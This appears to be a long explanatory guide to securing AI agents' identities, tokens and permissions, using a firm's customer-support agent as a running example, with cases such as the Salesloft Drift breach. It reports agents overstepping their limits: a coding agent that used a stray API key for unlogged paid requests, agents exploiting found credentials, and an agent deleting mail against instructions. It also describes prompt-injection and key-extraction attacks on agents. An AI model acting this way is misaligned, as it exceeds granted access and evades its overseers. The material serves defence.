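|---|---|
| An accountable identity for each agent, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it | The log names the support agent, and the inventory names Marta as its owner |
| Minimal, temporary and revocable access | A token opens the records that the current task needs, expires in minutes, and can be cancelled without stopping other programs |
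| Human involvement when the stakes rise | A refund waits for a member of staff |
| Separation of what the agent may do from what it decides to try | The database applies rules that the model cannot change |
| A tamper-evident record that the agent cannot alter | The agent has no permission to write to the log, and any later change to an entry is detectable |

A shared key and Marta's login both fail the first requirement, and a shared key also makes the second difficult to meet. An agent's own account can meet all five if the firm also records who launched the agent. A delegated token puts the person's name in the request, so nobody has to trace the agent back to that person through an inventory that may be out of date.

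NIST intends organisations to combine the tenets. Against a confused deputy, it calls for delegation, least privilege (granting no more access than the task needs), policy separation and deterministic access decisions. A deterministic decision gives the same answer to the same request under the same rules. A language model might refuse to show the warehouse worker an address nine times and agree the tenth, which illustrates NIST's view that "guardrails alone are insufficient".

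NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. Minimal access, for example, depends on which permissions each application offers, and chains of several agents are even harder to handle. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, plans demonstrations in company and consumer settings, followed by a practice guide with architectures and build details. For now, the tenets are more useful as questions to ask a supplier than as build instructions.

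Under an executive order of September 2026, US federal agencies now write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI, so this guidance appears under both terms. The project's concept paper, NCCoE's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), came out in February and uses the old term, while the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, refers to "SI agents". The new term doesn't mean that the guidance is for more powerful systems, and it covers the firm's support agent.

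### A correct name on a wrong action

Suppose the firm adopts delegated tokens, and while the agent is working on a task for Marta, a stranger's email leads it to open another customer's record. The log shows that the support agent read record 18204 on behalf of Marta. Both names are correct, but Marta never asked for that record. "On behalf of" identifies whose authority the agent used, but an investigator could easily misread it as evidence of what she wanted.

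Otsuka and colleagues describe a credential that proves more than which agent is calling. The agent's identity includes a fingerprint of the model and its software version, so any change to the model invalidates the credential. This would detect a substituted model but not the stranger's email, which changes neither the model nor its version.

Pankit Desai, co-founder of the security company Sequretek, says in PCQuest's *From human users to AI agents* that an employee may recognise that something they have permission to do isn't part of their job, but a firm can't assume that an agent will. Company permissions have always been somewhat too broad, partly because firms could rely on employees' judgement. A support worker who could open all 40,000 records would normally see no reason to send one customer's address to another.

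An agent may also use an identity that nobody assigned to it. Limiting each agent's account does little good if the agent can read a file containing credentials for an account with more access. NIST warns that even a tightly restricted agent may find abandoned credentials and use them to gain more access. Fiske's example is the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during cybersecurity evaluations. They found working Hugging Face credentials and shared access information with one another.

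Each agent still needs its own identity, because without one the firm can't limit it separately from the others or work out which agent to stop. But several commenters on NIST's August post argued that identity isn't sufficient. One of them, David Forbes of Block Vector Technologies, proposes in "Identity Is Not Authority" that each consequential action be checked against recognised authority before it happens, and refused when that authority can't be established. For the support agent, whose token doesn't name the customer it is answering, that would mean checking whether the record it is about to open belongs to that customer.

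## Keeping credentials from being stolen and reused

A log entry that names the support agent is accurate only if nobody else has the agent's credential. A thief can find the credential in code or configuration files, break into a vendor that stores its customers' tokens, or persuade the agent to reveal it. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* attributes 83% of the compromises it covers for the second half of 2025 to identity compromise. That figure includes attacks in which callers tricked people over the phone, so it doesn't measure the risk to agents specifically.

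### Keys left in code and configuration

A developer trying out an agent often pastes its key into a file beside the code, so anyone who shares the code also shares the key. GitGuardian, which sells software that searches for leaked secrets such as these keys, counted 28.65 million new ones in public code on the code-sharing site GitHub during 2025, 34% more than the year before. In January 2026 the company retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked. These figures come from *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026), a Help Net Security article that GitGuardian sponsored. The retest matters more to a defender than the count because it suggests that most owners of a leaked key never cancel it.

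Deleting a key from a file doesn't remove it from the project's history, because Git, the program that records that history, keeps every saved version. To test how easily an AI agent finds such leftover credentials, GitGuardian used ARTEX, a security-testing program in which the operator sets a goal and agents plan and carry out the attack. The researchers hid nine credentials in a mock project, some of them in old versions and side branches. In every run in which the agent investigated, it found eight of the nine. It began looking within 13 seconds, even when the prompt asked only for a general security assessment. The model declined to use the credentials, so the test measured only its ability to find them.

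Criminals use AI agents to find exposed credentials and sign in with them. ARTEX appeared on GitHub in July 2026 as a tool for authorised testing, and attackers adopted it within weeks, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026), published on 5 November, describes attackers using it to search GitHub for OAuth application secrets, which applications use to prove their identity to an authorization server. In one case, within five minutes of starting its search, an agent found a secret, signed in to Microsoft's cloud directory as the application's service principal, and began copying data from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's store for keys and passwords. Some of its requests failed because they used the wrong version of the vault's interface,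 and the agent corrected them about 28 seconds later without human help.

Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) points out that the five minutes describe one observed case, not an average. They also run from the start of the search, not from when the secret became public, which could have been years earlier. The case therefore doesn't measure the time between a leak and its first abuse, which GitGuardian says has shrunk, though that claim may well be true. GitGuardian names ARTEX as the tool used, while Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says Microsoft attributed the case to agentic software in general. Either way, a firm that scans its code once a night could learn of such a theft many hours after it had finished.

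Google's threat researchers reported similar activity in September. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* describes how an attacker used an AI coding chatbot and a group of agents to plan, build and run a mass theft of credentials in less than six hours. The researchers separately found an exposed server holding more than 23,800 secrets, with a dashboard for sorting and checking them. One firm can lose dozens of secrets, so the number of victims may be much smaller than the number of secrets. The secrets included keys for AI services, whose resale value is rising. The average advertised price of an AI account more than doubled during 2026. Thieves have also begun searching the configuration files of AI development tools. The kitchen equipment firm's coding assistant keeps its key to the web shop in such a file.

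CyberInsider also reports Google's caution that none of this is fully autonomous hacking, because the agents coordinate established tools and nobody has seen them both discover and exploit unknown flaws in real systems from end to end. This offers limited reassurance about stolen credentials, since an attacker can use a leaked key without finding an unknown flaw.

A key in a configuration file is also available to the firm's own agents. In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a developer describes running ten sessions of a coding agent at once. One session used up its subscription allowance and, instead of stopping, wrote a program that took an API key from a file in its working folder. The program made 1,917 paid requests in a day, costing about $453. None of them appeared in the agent's request log, and the developer found them on the bill. This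 is one user's report, but it illustrates how an agent can go beyond its task by using a credential that nobody gave it.

### The Salesloft Drift breach

A firm can keep credentials out of its own files and still have its tokens stolen from a vendor. Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft, stored the OAuth tokens that connected it to many businesses' customer databases at Salesforce. Anyone who copied those tokens could enter the databases of hundreds of companies.

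*Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, an alert from the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, reports that Salesloft confirmed intruders had access to its development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens. According to Adversa AI's *OWASP ASI03* (2026), the intruders went from Salesloft's GitHub account to Drift's rented Amazon servers, and then to the stored refresh tokens. Adversa sells AI security products, and its account is second-hand.

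The fullest account of the theft is *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, by Google's investigators (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). It reports that the thieves took data from Salesforce customers from 8 August until at least 18 August. They first counted the records of customer accounts, pending sales, users and support cases, then exported large volumes of data. One query returned users' names, email addresses, telephone numbers, job titles and last logins, and another requested up to 10,000 support cases at a time.

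The thieves then searched the stolen data for more credentials, including passwords, Amazon access keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Support cases are a good place to look because customers paste passwords into them when they ask for help. Larsen and colleagues judged that the campaign's main purpose was to collect credentials. In the terms used earlier to calculate reach, the Salesforce data was R₀, and the thieves mainly wanted R₁. According to McDermott Will & Schulte, some of the affected companies thought the thieves wanted contact details and support information for later attacks, though the thieves could easily have wanted these as well as credentials.

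On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce. Salesloft at first indicated that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August Google reported that the thieves had also used tokens from Drift's email product, on 9 August, to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. A company that had checked only its Salesforce records would have missed this access. Google then advised every Drift customer to treat any token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

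Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Later reports often omit "potentially"; Adversa AI, for example, writes of 700 breached organisations. Adversa AI's list of victims includes the security companies Cloudflare, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks, so the victims weren't only firms that neglect security. The list also includes Google, although Google says it had never been a Drift customer.

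The thieves never had to log in, so strong passwords and multi-factor login didn't stop them. Like Marta's consent, those checks came before the server issued a token, and anyone with a copy of the token could skip them. Salesforce received valid tokens from an application that each customer had approved, and Larsen and colleagues found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform.

The thieves' requests came from rented servers and exit points of Tor, a network that hides where its users are, according to Google's list of their network addresses. Each customer's database would probably have refused these requests if it had accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's own addresses. But that check wouldn't stop a thief working from inside an approved network. In the six-hour campaign that Google reported in September 2026, the attacker ran the agents in a victim's own cloud environment, so their requests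 came from legitimate addresses.

Attackers still use vendors to reach their customers. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) describes how a compromise of ConnectWise, an IT software vendor, led to the abuse of application credentials in Microsoft 365. Help Net Security reports that the attackers, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0940 and considers aligned with the Chinese state, tried to sign in to accounts at more than 2,250 organisations. The number of successful break-ins may be far lower.

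The kitchen equipment firm faces the same risk if another company hosts its support agent. It can't inspect the host's servers, but it can ask how the host stores customers' tokens and disconnect products that nobody uses. It can also keep its customer records free of passwords, which were much of what the Drift thieves were looking for.

### Agents that reveal their own keys

If an agent can read a key, an attacker may be able to get the key by asking the agent for it. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, describes how this happened to one of its researchers in March 2026. The researcher was running agents on a rented server and controlled them through a web page that required a Google login. An AI tool had written the page's code, and a flaw in the code silently switched off the login check, so anyone on the internet could use the page for several days. An attacker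 found the page, asked an agent for the API key to its model provider, and got it. The attacker also installed their own credential on the server to be able to return.

The attacker used the stolen key for three weeks. The model credits he consumed would have been worth about $600,000, but the provider had given them to METR for free, so no bill arrived. The provider also didn't allow spending limits on that kind of key. METR's staff were used to heavy usage and spurious error messages because they run large tests on unreleased models. Their usage dashboard didn't show everyone the requests that the provider had refused for exceeding its limits. METR believes the damage stopped at one key, partly because the researcher had no access to sensitive data.

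Okta, which sells identity products, got a similar result in a test of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people control through messaging services. IT Brew's *How Okta exposed open source AI agents’ security flaws* reports that the testers gave the agent full access to a computer and played an attacker who had taken over its owner's chat account. The agent could refuse risky actions, but the testers eventually got it to send them an OAuth token. Jeremy Kirk of Okta said such manipulation has to be "long and slow", though METR's attacker seems to have had an easier time. Okta's result comes from one test of a very permissive set-up.

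Both attackers could talk to the agent directly, but Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* found that someone who could only leave text on GitHub might also obtain a key. It examined an automated version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that reads comments and proposed changes. The designers had hidden secrets from the commands the agent ran, but its tool for reading files lacked that protection and could expose the agent's API key. The firm could instruct its agents never to reveal a key, but the model that must follow this instruction is the same one the attacker is trying to persuade.

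### How much a short lifetime helps

A token that expires soon limits how long a thief can use it, but how much he can take in that time also depends on how fast he copies records. If he copies r records a second and the token has t seconds left, he gets r × t records, up to the 40,000 in the database.

| Time left on the token | At 1 record a second | At 50 records a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3,600 | All 40,000, after 800 seconds |
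| 5 minutes | 300 | 15,000 |
| 1 minute | 60 | 3,000 |

A one-hour token therefore doesn't prevent a fast thief from exporting everything. If the agent always has a live token and the thief steals it at a random moment, in 78% of cases he has the 800 seconds he needs for a full copy. To hold him to 300 records, the support agent's normal daily use, the token would have to expire within six seconds. Limiting the database to one record a second would be more effective, because a full copy would then take just over 11 hours and require 12 one-hour tokens in succession.

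Short lifetimes protect much better against old copies of credentials. A one-hour token in a log, a backup or an earlier version of the code has expired by the time most people could find it. None of the secrets that GitGuardian confirmed in 2022 would have worked in 2026 if they had been one-hour tokens.

But the secret in Microsoft's five-minute case was an application secret, not an access token, and its holder can use it to request new access tokens until someone cancels it. A refresh token works in much the same way. Vinay Thakker of KloudStax told Help Net Security that a refresh token stored beside a short-lived token is "a long-lived secret by another name". A thief could therefore keep access for as long as the longest-lived credential stored in the same place remains valid.

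Refresh token rotation, described in the OAuth 2.1 draft, reduces this risk. Each time the agent's software uses its refresh token, the server issues a new one and cancels the old one. If a thief uses a stolen copy first, the agent's software will later present the cancelled token. The server can then detect that two parties hold it and block both. The support agent renews every hour, so the thief has at most an hour, which is still enough to copy the database at 50 records a second. A forgotten chatbot's software never presents the old token, so the theft may never be detected. Token Security's count of never-used chatbots suggests that this gap could be common.

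### Tying a token to its holder

A stolen bearer token works because the application doesn't check whether the caller is the party it was issued to. Two OAuth standards add that check. The newer one, RFC 9449 (2023), defines Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which NIST says can mitigate many kinds of token theft. With DPoP, the support agent's request to the database would work as follows.

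1. The agent's software creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key, with which it can sign messages, and gives out the public key, with which others can check its signatures.
2. When it requests a token, it sends the authorization server a short signed proof and the public key. The server puts a fingerprint of that key into the token.
3. With each request to the database, the software sends the token and a new proof. The proof states the type of request, the address it is going to and the time, and contains a one-time identifier and a fingerprint of the token.
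4. The database checks the signature, compares the key with the fingerprint in the token, and confirms that the proof matches the request.

A thief who copies only the token can't produce the proof. If he copies a proof as well, it works only briefly and for one type of request to one address. But the proof doesn't cover search terms or the body of the request, so he might be able to reuse it before it expires to look up a different customer. The database should therefore also remember the identifiers of recent proofs and refuse repeats.

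The older standard, RFC 8705, uses mutual TLS. When a browser opens a secure connection, normally only the website presents a certificate. In mutual TLS the caller presents one too, and the authorization server puts the fingerprint of the caller's certificate into the token. The database then accepts the token only over a connection made with the same certificate, so the agent's software doesn't have to sign a proof for each request. But many companies have equipment at the edge of their network that ends the secure connection and opens another one inside, and that equipment must pass the caller's certificate details on to the database. DPoP avoids this problem because its proof travels inside the request.

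With either standard, the firm has to protect the private key. If the key is in the same file as the token, a thief will take both. A security chip can sign messages without releasing the key, so a thief can't steal it. If he controls the machine, he can still have the chip sign requests for him, but only until the firm removes him from the machine.

Marta can't turn on either protection herself. The database company has to issue tokens tied to a key and check them on every request. An application that doesn't check the fingerprint will accept the token as an ordinary bearer token.

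### Identity without a stored secret

The agent's software still has to prove its identity when it first asks for a token, which is usually why a secret ends up in a configuration file. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a set of standards that remove the need for that secret. It relies on attestation, in which a program gets its identity from evidence about what it is and where it runs.

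Suppose the support agent runs on a rented server. A small identity service on the same server has already shown which machine it is on, using evidence from the cloud provider. When the agent's software starts, it requests an identity from this service. The service checks with the operating system which program is calling and looks for that program on a list the firm has approved. If the program is on the list, it receives a short-lived certificate in the support agent's name, which the service renews before it expires, so the developer has no password or key to paste anywhere.

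Microsoft offers a similar mechanism, managed identities, for programs that run in its cloud. Infobae reports that Microsoft recommends moving to them wherever a service supports them.

Attestation can't tell apart programs that fit the same description. If the coding assistant installs a malicious package and runs it in its own process, that package can obtain the assistant's identity. SPIFFE can issue identities as tokens as well as certificates, and anyone who copies a token can use it until it expires.

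If an outside database company doesn't accept the firm's certificates, the agent's software has to exchange its certificate for an OAuth token that the company accepts. Agents on employees' laptops are harder to cover because no cloud provider can vouch for the machine. NIST expects such agents to remain in use and warns that running them locally encourages people to keep static credentials in files.

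### Keeping the credential out of the agent's view

A vault is an encrypted store that releases a secret to an authorised caller. It keeps the secret out of the code, but once the agent's software has fetched the secret, the agent may be able to read and repeat it. A credential proxy never gives the secret to the agent. The agent sends its request without a credential, and the proxy checks which agent is calling and where the request is going. If both are acceptable, the proxy adds the credential and passes the request on. Thakker says that in the strongest arrangements, the proxy obtains a new, short-lived credential limited to that one call. For services that accept only a fixed API key, he considers a proxy the only way to keep the key from the agent.

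He also lists ways proxies go wrong. A proxy that adds credentials to whatever the agent sends is a confused deputy, and an agent following a stranger's instructions could make it send the key to the stranger's server. A list of approved destinations prevents that. If every agent shares one credential behind the proxy, the application's log doesn't show which agent made a request. Putting the vault on the same machine as the agent only moves the secret elsewhere on that machine.

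A proxy also gathers many credentials in one place, which makes it worth attacking. Cyber Security News' *Hackers Exploit AI Infrastructure to Steal API Keys* describes Microsoft research on intruders who targeted exposed AI services, including LiteLLM, a gateway that companies use to send requests to AI models. The gateway gave the intruders a path to the companies' keys for model providers. A proxy therefore needs at least as much protection as the credentials it holds.

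None of these controls would have covered all the thefts described above.

| Control | Secret in public code | Drift's stored tokens | METR's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived tokens | An old token is useless, but an application secret still works | Little effect, because the thieves had refresh tokens | The stolen key would have expired, but the attacker could have returned for another |
| Token tied to a private key | Useless unless the private key leaked too | Useless to the thieves if Drift kept its private keys elsewhere | Useless on the attacker's own machine |
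| Attested identity | No stored secret to leak | Protects Drift's own programs, but not its customers' tokens | Replaces the fixed key only if the model provider accepts it |
| Credential proxy | No key in the agent's code | The tokens move to the proxy, and thieves would attack that | The agent has no key to reveal, but the attacker could still send it work |

As the last entry suggests, none of these controls stops a hijacked agent from misusing access it legitimately holds. Suppose the kitchen equipment firm adopts all of them, and a stranger's email still leads the support agent to open another customer's record. Every check passes because nobody has stolen a credential. The certificate shows that the right software is running on the right server, the proxy finds the database on its list and adds a five-minute token, and the proof carries the correct signature.

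## Setting permissions and deciding what needs approval

When a stranger's email misleads the support agent, the damage depends on what the agent's account is allowed to do. The usual rule is least privilege, which means giving an account only the permissions it needs. This suits fixed software such as the nightly job that copies orders into the accounting system, because a programmer can list every request the code makes and permit only those. Nobody can list the support agent's requests in advance, because the model chooses them after reading each message. A question about a late parcel needs one record, while a question about a wedding present may need two.

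In its August post, NIST adds that an agent with a broad goal may try several routes to it, much faster than a person could. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents are designed to look for another path when the first is denied. Refusing one request may therefore not stop the agent. An agent can also stay within its permissions and still exceed its task, so the firm has to consider the worst an agent could do with each permission as well as whether the job needs it.

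### The permissions one mailbox offers

The firm can grant only the permissions that an application's owner has defined. Suppose its support inbox is on Gmail. Google publishes the scopes that a program may request, and these are the main ones for reading and sending mail:

| Scope | What it permits |
|---|---|
| gmail.metadata | See labels and headers, but not the text of messages |
| gmail.readonly | View all messages and settings |
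| gmail.send | Send mail |
| gmail.compose | Manage drafts and send mail |
| gmail.modify | Read, compose and send, but not delete permanently without using the trash |
| mail.google.com | All of the above, and permanent deletion |

None of these scopes can be limited to one sender, label or date. To read today's messages, the agent needs permission to read all 12,000, including the one with the supplier's password. The scope for managing drafts also permits sending, so it wouldn't be enough if the firm wanted the agent only to write drafts for staff to check and send. Google has narrower scopes that work only while someone is using an add-on, but the support agent runs unattended.

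The narrowest pair of permissions that covers the agent's job is gmail.readonly and gmail.send. If the firm can't narrow these further, it can reduce the data the agent can reach. It could forward new support messages to a separate mailbox, connect the agent only to that one, and delete everything there after a month. The agent then couldn't access the supplier's old password, or the web shop's reset links if the firm sent them to another address.

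### Separate accounts, and a token for each task

The firm can also use separate accounts for reading and sending email. The agent would use one with gmail.readonly, and a small ordinary program would use the other, with gmail.send. The agent would pass its reply to the program, which would send it only to the address the customer wrote from. Vivek Vuppala, who described the over-helpful company assistant in Biometric Update, recommends a similar division. In his version, the agent's connection can only check who has access to a dashboard, while a separate service holds the permission to change that access and acts only on a recorded approval. This division adds little more than a clearer log unless the second program applies rules of its own, such as the limit on addresses.

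A token that opens all 40,000 customer records also gives more access than any one message requires. When a message arrives, the firm's software could instead request a new token that works for a few minutes and only for the sender's record. As with Hardy's capabilities, something other than the model has to identify the sender.

Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, define a way to ask for such a token. A scope is a short label, such as "customers.read", with no room for a record number or an amount of money. Their standard, RFC 9396, adds a field called `authorization_details`, which can hold both. The support agent's software might send this:

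```json
{
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "customer_record",
      "locations": ["https://database.example/customers"],
      "actions": ["read"],
      "datatypes": ["orders"],
      "identifier": "18204"
    }
  ]
}
```

The "type" tells the authorization server which other fields to expect, and the database company defines the types it supports. The remaining fields limit the token to reading the orders in record 18204 at that address. If an entry lists several actions and several kinds of data, it covers every combination. An entry that lists "read" and "write" for "orders" and "contacts" would include permission to change contacts. An application that needs only to read contacts and write orders has to send two entries.

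The server must reject any type or field it doesn't recognise, because a server that ignored a misspelled "identifier" might issue a token for every record. A request can also carry ordinary scopes, and the database company decides how scopes and fields combine. The firm should therefore check that an old "customers.read" scope doesn't restore the access that the new field removed.

A narrow access token also doesn't change what Marta originally consented to. If she approved access to every customer, the refresh token can still be used to get a broader access token later, so the firm should store the refresh token where the agent can't use it. The larger obstacle is that the database company has to support the standard. If it does, its server can list the types it accepts, but RFC 9396 has no standard way to describe what each type contains. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi,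 2026) proposes one, but it was still a draft in June 2026. Until something like it is in use, developers have to read each company's documentation.

### Limits on volume

Even if the database company offers only the "read customers" permission, it may be able to limit how many records the agent reads. The agent normally needs about 300 a day. With a daily cap of 400, a thief would need at least 100 days to copy the database, and the agent's search for the customer with a nickname would stop after at most 400 records. A busy day after a product recall could exceed the cap, so someone has to be able to raise it quickly.

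The database or a gateway in front of it should do the counting. If the agent's own software does it, a thief who uses the token from elsewhere avoids the limit. No cap would prevent the stranger's email from exposing one other customer, because that takes only one record.

An agent may keep trying after each refusal, so it also helps to limit how many it can receive before a person decides. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such a limit in its coding agent. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops deciding automatically and asks the user.

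### A policy the model cannot change

Software outside the model can enforce all these limits by checking each request against a policy. South recommends separating the component that intercepts a request from the service that decides whether to allow it. At the firm, a gateway would receive the agent's request to read record 18204 and send the decision service the agent's name, the action, the record number and the sender of the message the agent is answering. The decision service would reply "allow" or "deny", and the gateway would forward or refuse the request accordingly. The OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards, is standardising these messages as AuthZEN so that one decision service can work with many gateways.

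The gateway must get the sender's address from the mail system, because a misled agent could report a false one. The gateway must also be the only route to the database. The credential proxy that adds the agent's token to each request is a good place for it, since requests that bypass the proxy carry no token.

It is tempting to let a language model sort tools into categories such as "spends money" and then write one rule for each category. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this approach on 120 tools. When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each category, the model's sorting let through 14% of the tools that the rules should have blocked. Yan concludes that it isn't reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on its own. The support agent has only a few tools, so the firm can write its rules by hand:

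| Action | Decision |
|---|---|
| Read the record whose email address matches the sender's | Allow |
| Ask the carrier's agent about a parcel in that record | Allow |
| Reply to the address the message came from | Allow |
| Read any other single record | Ask a member of staff |
| Request a refund | Ask a member of staff |
| Run a search that returns more than five records | Deny |
| Change or export customer records | Deny |
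| Send mail to any other address | Deny |
| Anything not listed | Deny |

When the customer asks about her casserole dish, her address matches record 18204. The agent reads the record, asks the carrier's agent about the parcel and replies, without asking anyone for approval.

When the stranger's message leads the agent to request another customer's record, the addresses don't match, so the gateway sends the request to a member of staff for approval. The attack fails if she refuses, but if she approves, nothing else stops it, because the policy allows replies to the sender and the reply can contain the other customer's home address. A rule that tracked where the data in a reply came from would prevent that disclosure.

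The policy also relies on the sender's address being genuine. If an attacker forges a customer's address, the agent will open her record. The reply will still go to her real address, provided the program that sends it ignores the separate "reply to" address that an email can specify. But if the attacker has taken over her mailbox, the agent will treat him as the customer under every rule in the table.

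### What an approval should contain

A member of staff can judge a request only if the prompt shows what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let actions through without looking at them, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some reports involving both problems. A typical poor prompt showed a command to run a script but not what the script would do to the user's files.

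For the support agent, "Allow customer lookup 27511?" would be equally unhelpful. A better prompt would name both the sender of the message and the customer whose record the agent is trying to open, and show that they are different people. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts also show whether an action can be undone. For example, the firm can cancel a refund request, but it can't take back a home address once the agent has sent it to a stranger.

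The gateway should write this description from its own data, because a misled agent might describe the request as routine. Anthropic takes a similar precaution in Claude Code. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the model that reviews the agent's proposed actions sees those actions and the user's messages, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to allow something dangerous.

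The agent must also be unable to approve its own requests. An agent that controls Marta's browser could click "approve" on any page where she is signed in. If the firm sent an approval link to the support inbox, the support agent could use it if it had a tool for opening links. For risky actions, Vuppala wants a confirmation that the agent can't produce, such as a tap on a passkey (a sign-in key kept on the person's device) or a biometric check. He also wants the approval to cover only what the person saw, work only once, and expire if unused. When the system carries out the action, it should also check that the approver still has authority over the resource, because she may have changed jobs since she approved it.

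### Approval on another device

Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), the standard that sends a prompt to a person's phone, keeps the decision away from the machine the agent is using. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, designed it for cases such as a bank teller who needs to verify a customer at the counter. If the firm used it for a refund, it would work like this:

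1. The agent's software asks the authorization server for permission to make the refund. It proves its own identity and names Marta as the person to ask. It can describe the refund in the `authorization_details` field, which also works with CIBA.
2. The server immediately returns a request number and an expiry time. In the standard's example, the request expires after 120 seconds.
3. The server contacts Marta's phone. She proves her identity, reads what the agent wants to do, and approves or refuses.
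4. If she approves, the server issues a token. The agent's software can keep checking for it, wait for a notification and then collect it, or have the server deliver it. In the first two cases, the request number works only for that software, and only until it obtains the token.

Two minutes is too short if Marta is in a meeting. The software can request more time, and the agent can work on other messages while it waits.

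The request can also include a "binding message", a short text that the standard suggests showing on both devices so that Marta can check that the prompt belongs to her transaction. South suggests using it to give her detailed context about the agent's action, but Fernandez and colleagues recommend a short message in plain characters, such as a random code. A code is also safer here because an attacker may be able to influence a message that the agent writes. The refund details belong in the structured request.

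CIBA has an optional defence against unwanted prompts. The software has to ask the user for a secret code before sending each prompt, and it must not store the code. This works at a bank counter, where the customer is present, but an agent working overnight has nobody to ask, so the server needs another way to limit how many prompts the agent can send.

### Why people approve without reading

NIST warned on 27 August 2026 that relying too heavily on human approval creates a severe risk of consent fatigue. It compares the problem to "MFA bombing", in which an attacker who has a person's password sends login prompts to her phone until she accepts one. If an agent asks for approval too often, its user can get into the habit of clicking "allow" just to keep the work moving. The log then shows that the user approved each action, even though she may not have considered any of them.

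The largest measurements come from Anthropic, which benefits if customers trust its automatic reviewer. Around the reviewer's launch in March 2026, the company reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless.

Anthropic's experiment is better evidence of carelessness. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were working in a study environment, not on their own projects, and may have cared less about the result. Even so, most people who approved a dangerous command had been answering prompts about the same kind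 of work minutes earlier.

Reducing the number of approval prompts may not be enough to make people careful. Yan asked 113 people outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of them beyond its assigned task. One group decided on all 18 actions and approved 40.3% of the prompts for actions beyond the task. In a second group, a model allowed eight actions and left the other ten to the participants, who approved 46.1% of the prompts for actions beyond the task. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. Its members saw only 10.9 prompts on average, but approved 66.8% of those for actions beyond the task.

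Part of that difference arises because people who chose "never" got no prompt to refuse. But the third group also blocked fewer of the seven actions overall, about 40% compared with roughly 60% in the first group. Yan later recruited extra people for the third group alone, so assignment wasn't fully random, and nobody had real money or data at stake. The most useful result may be that participants chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was already waiting. A firm that marks most of its policy "ask" will likewise leave its staff to make most decisions while an agent waits.

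Organizations should also be cautious about letting software learn from approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. If the gateway started allowing refunds automatically after Marta had approved fifty, it might be relying on approvals she gave in haste.

### Approving a plan in advance

NIST points to pre-approved "flight plans", which AI companies are developing, as one remedy. The person approves a set of intended actions once, instead of each action as it comes up. NIST says these plans can keep sensitive information out of prompts and help reduce consent fatigue. @IT, a Japanese technology publication, interprets the idea of flight plans to mean that a system should stop the agent when it leaves the plan, but NIST doesn't say that in its post.

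Suppose the firm recalls a pan and wants the agent to write to the 60 customers who bought it. If reading each record and sending each message needed approval, Marta would get 120 prompts. With a plan, she would approve the list of customers, the text and a five o'clock deadline, and the gateway would block anything else. The gateway has to enforce the plan because the agent may not follow one that exists only in its instructions. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

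There is some evidence that people examine plans more carefully than single actions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of permission requests. Users may reject many plans because the proposed code is poor rather than unsafe, so the gap is stronger evidence of attention than of good security decisions.

South warns that approving flexible work in advance conflicts with least privilege, because the plan has to include whatever the agent might need. The recall suits advance approval because Marta knows the customers and the text beforehand. A plan to "resolve today's complaints" would have to cover so many records and refunds that approving it would be almost the same as granting the broad token.

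### What tight permissions cost

Some people argue that these controls remove what makes agents useful. Auth0's *Agents Can Either Be Useful or Secure* claims that access to more services makes an agent both more useful and easier to attack, and that an agent restricted to one system is "safe but useless". Auth0, an identity company owned by Okta, bases this on 10,000 simulated attack runs "across agent archetypes", but doesn't explain which models or attacks it used or how it measured usefulness. The article then presents Auth0's and Okta's products as the way out of the trade-off. The general claim is plausible, but the number of runs adds little support for it.

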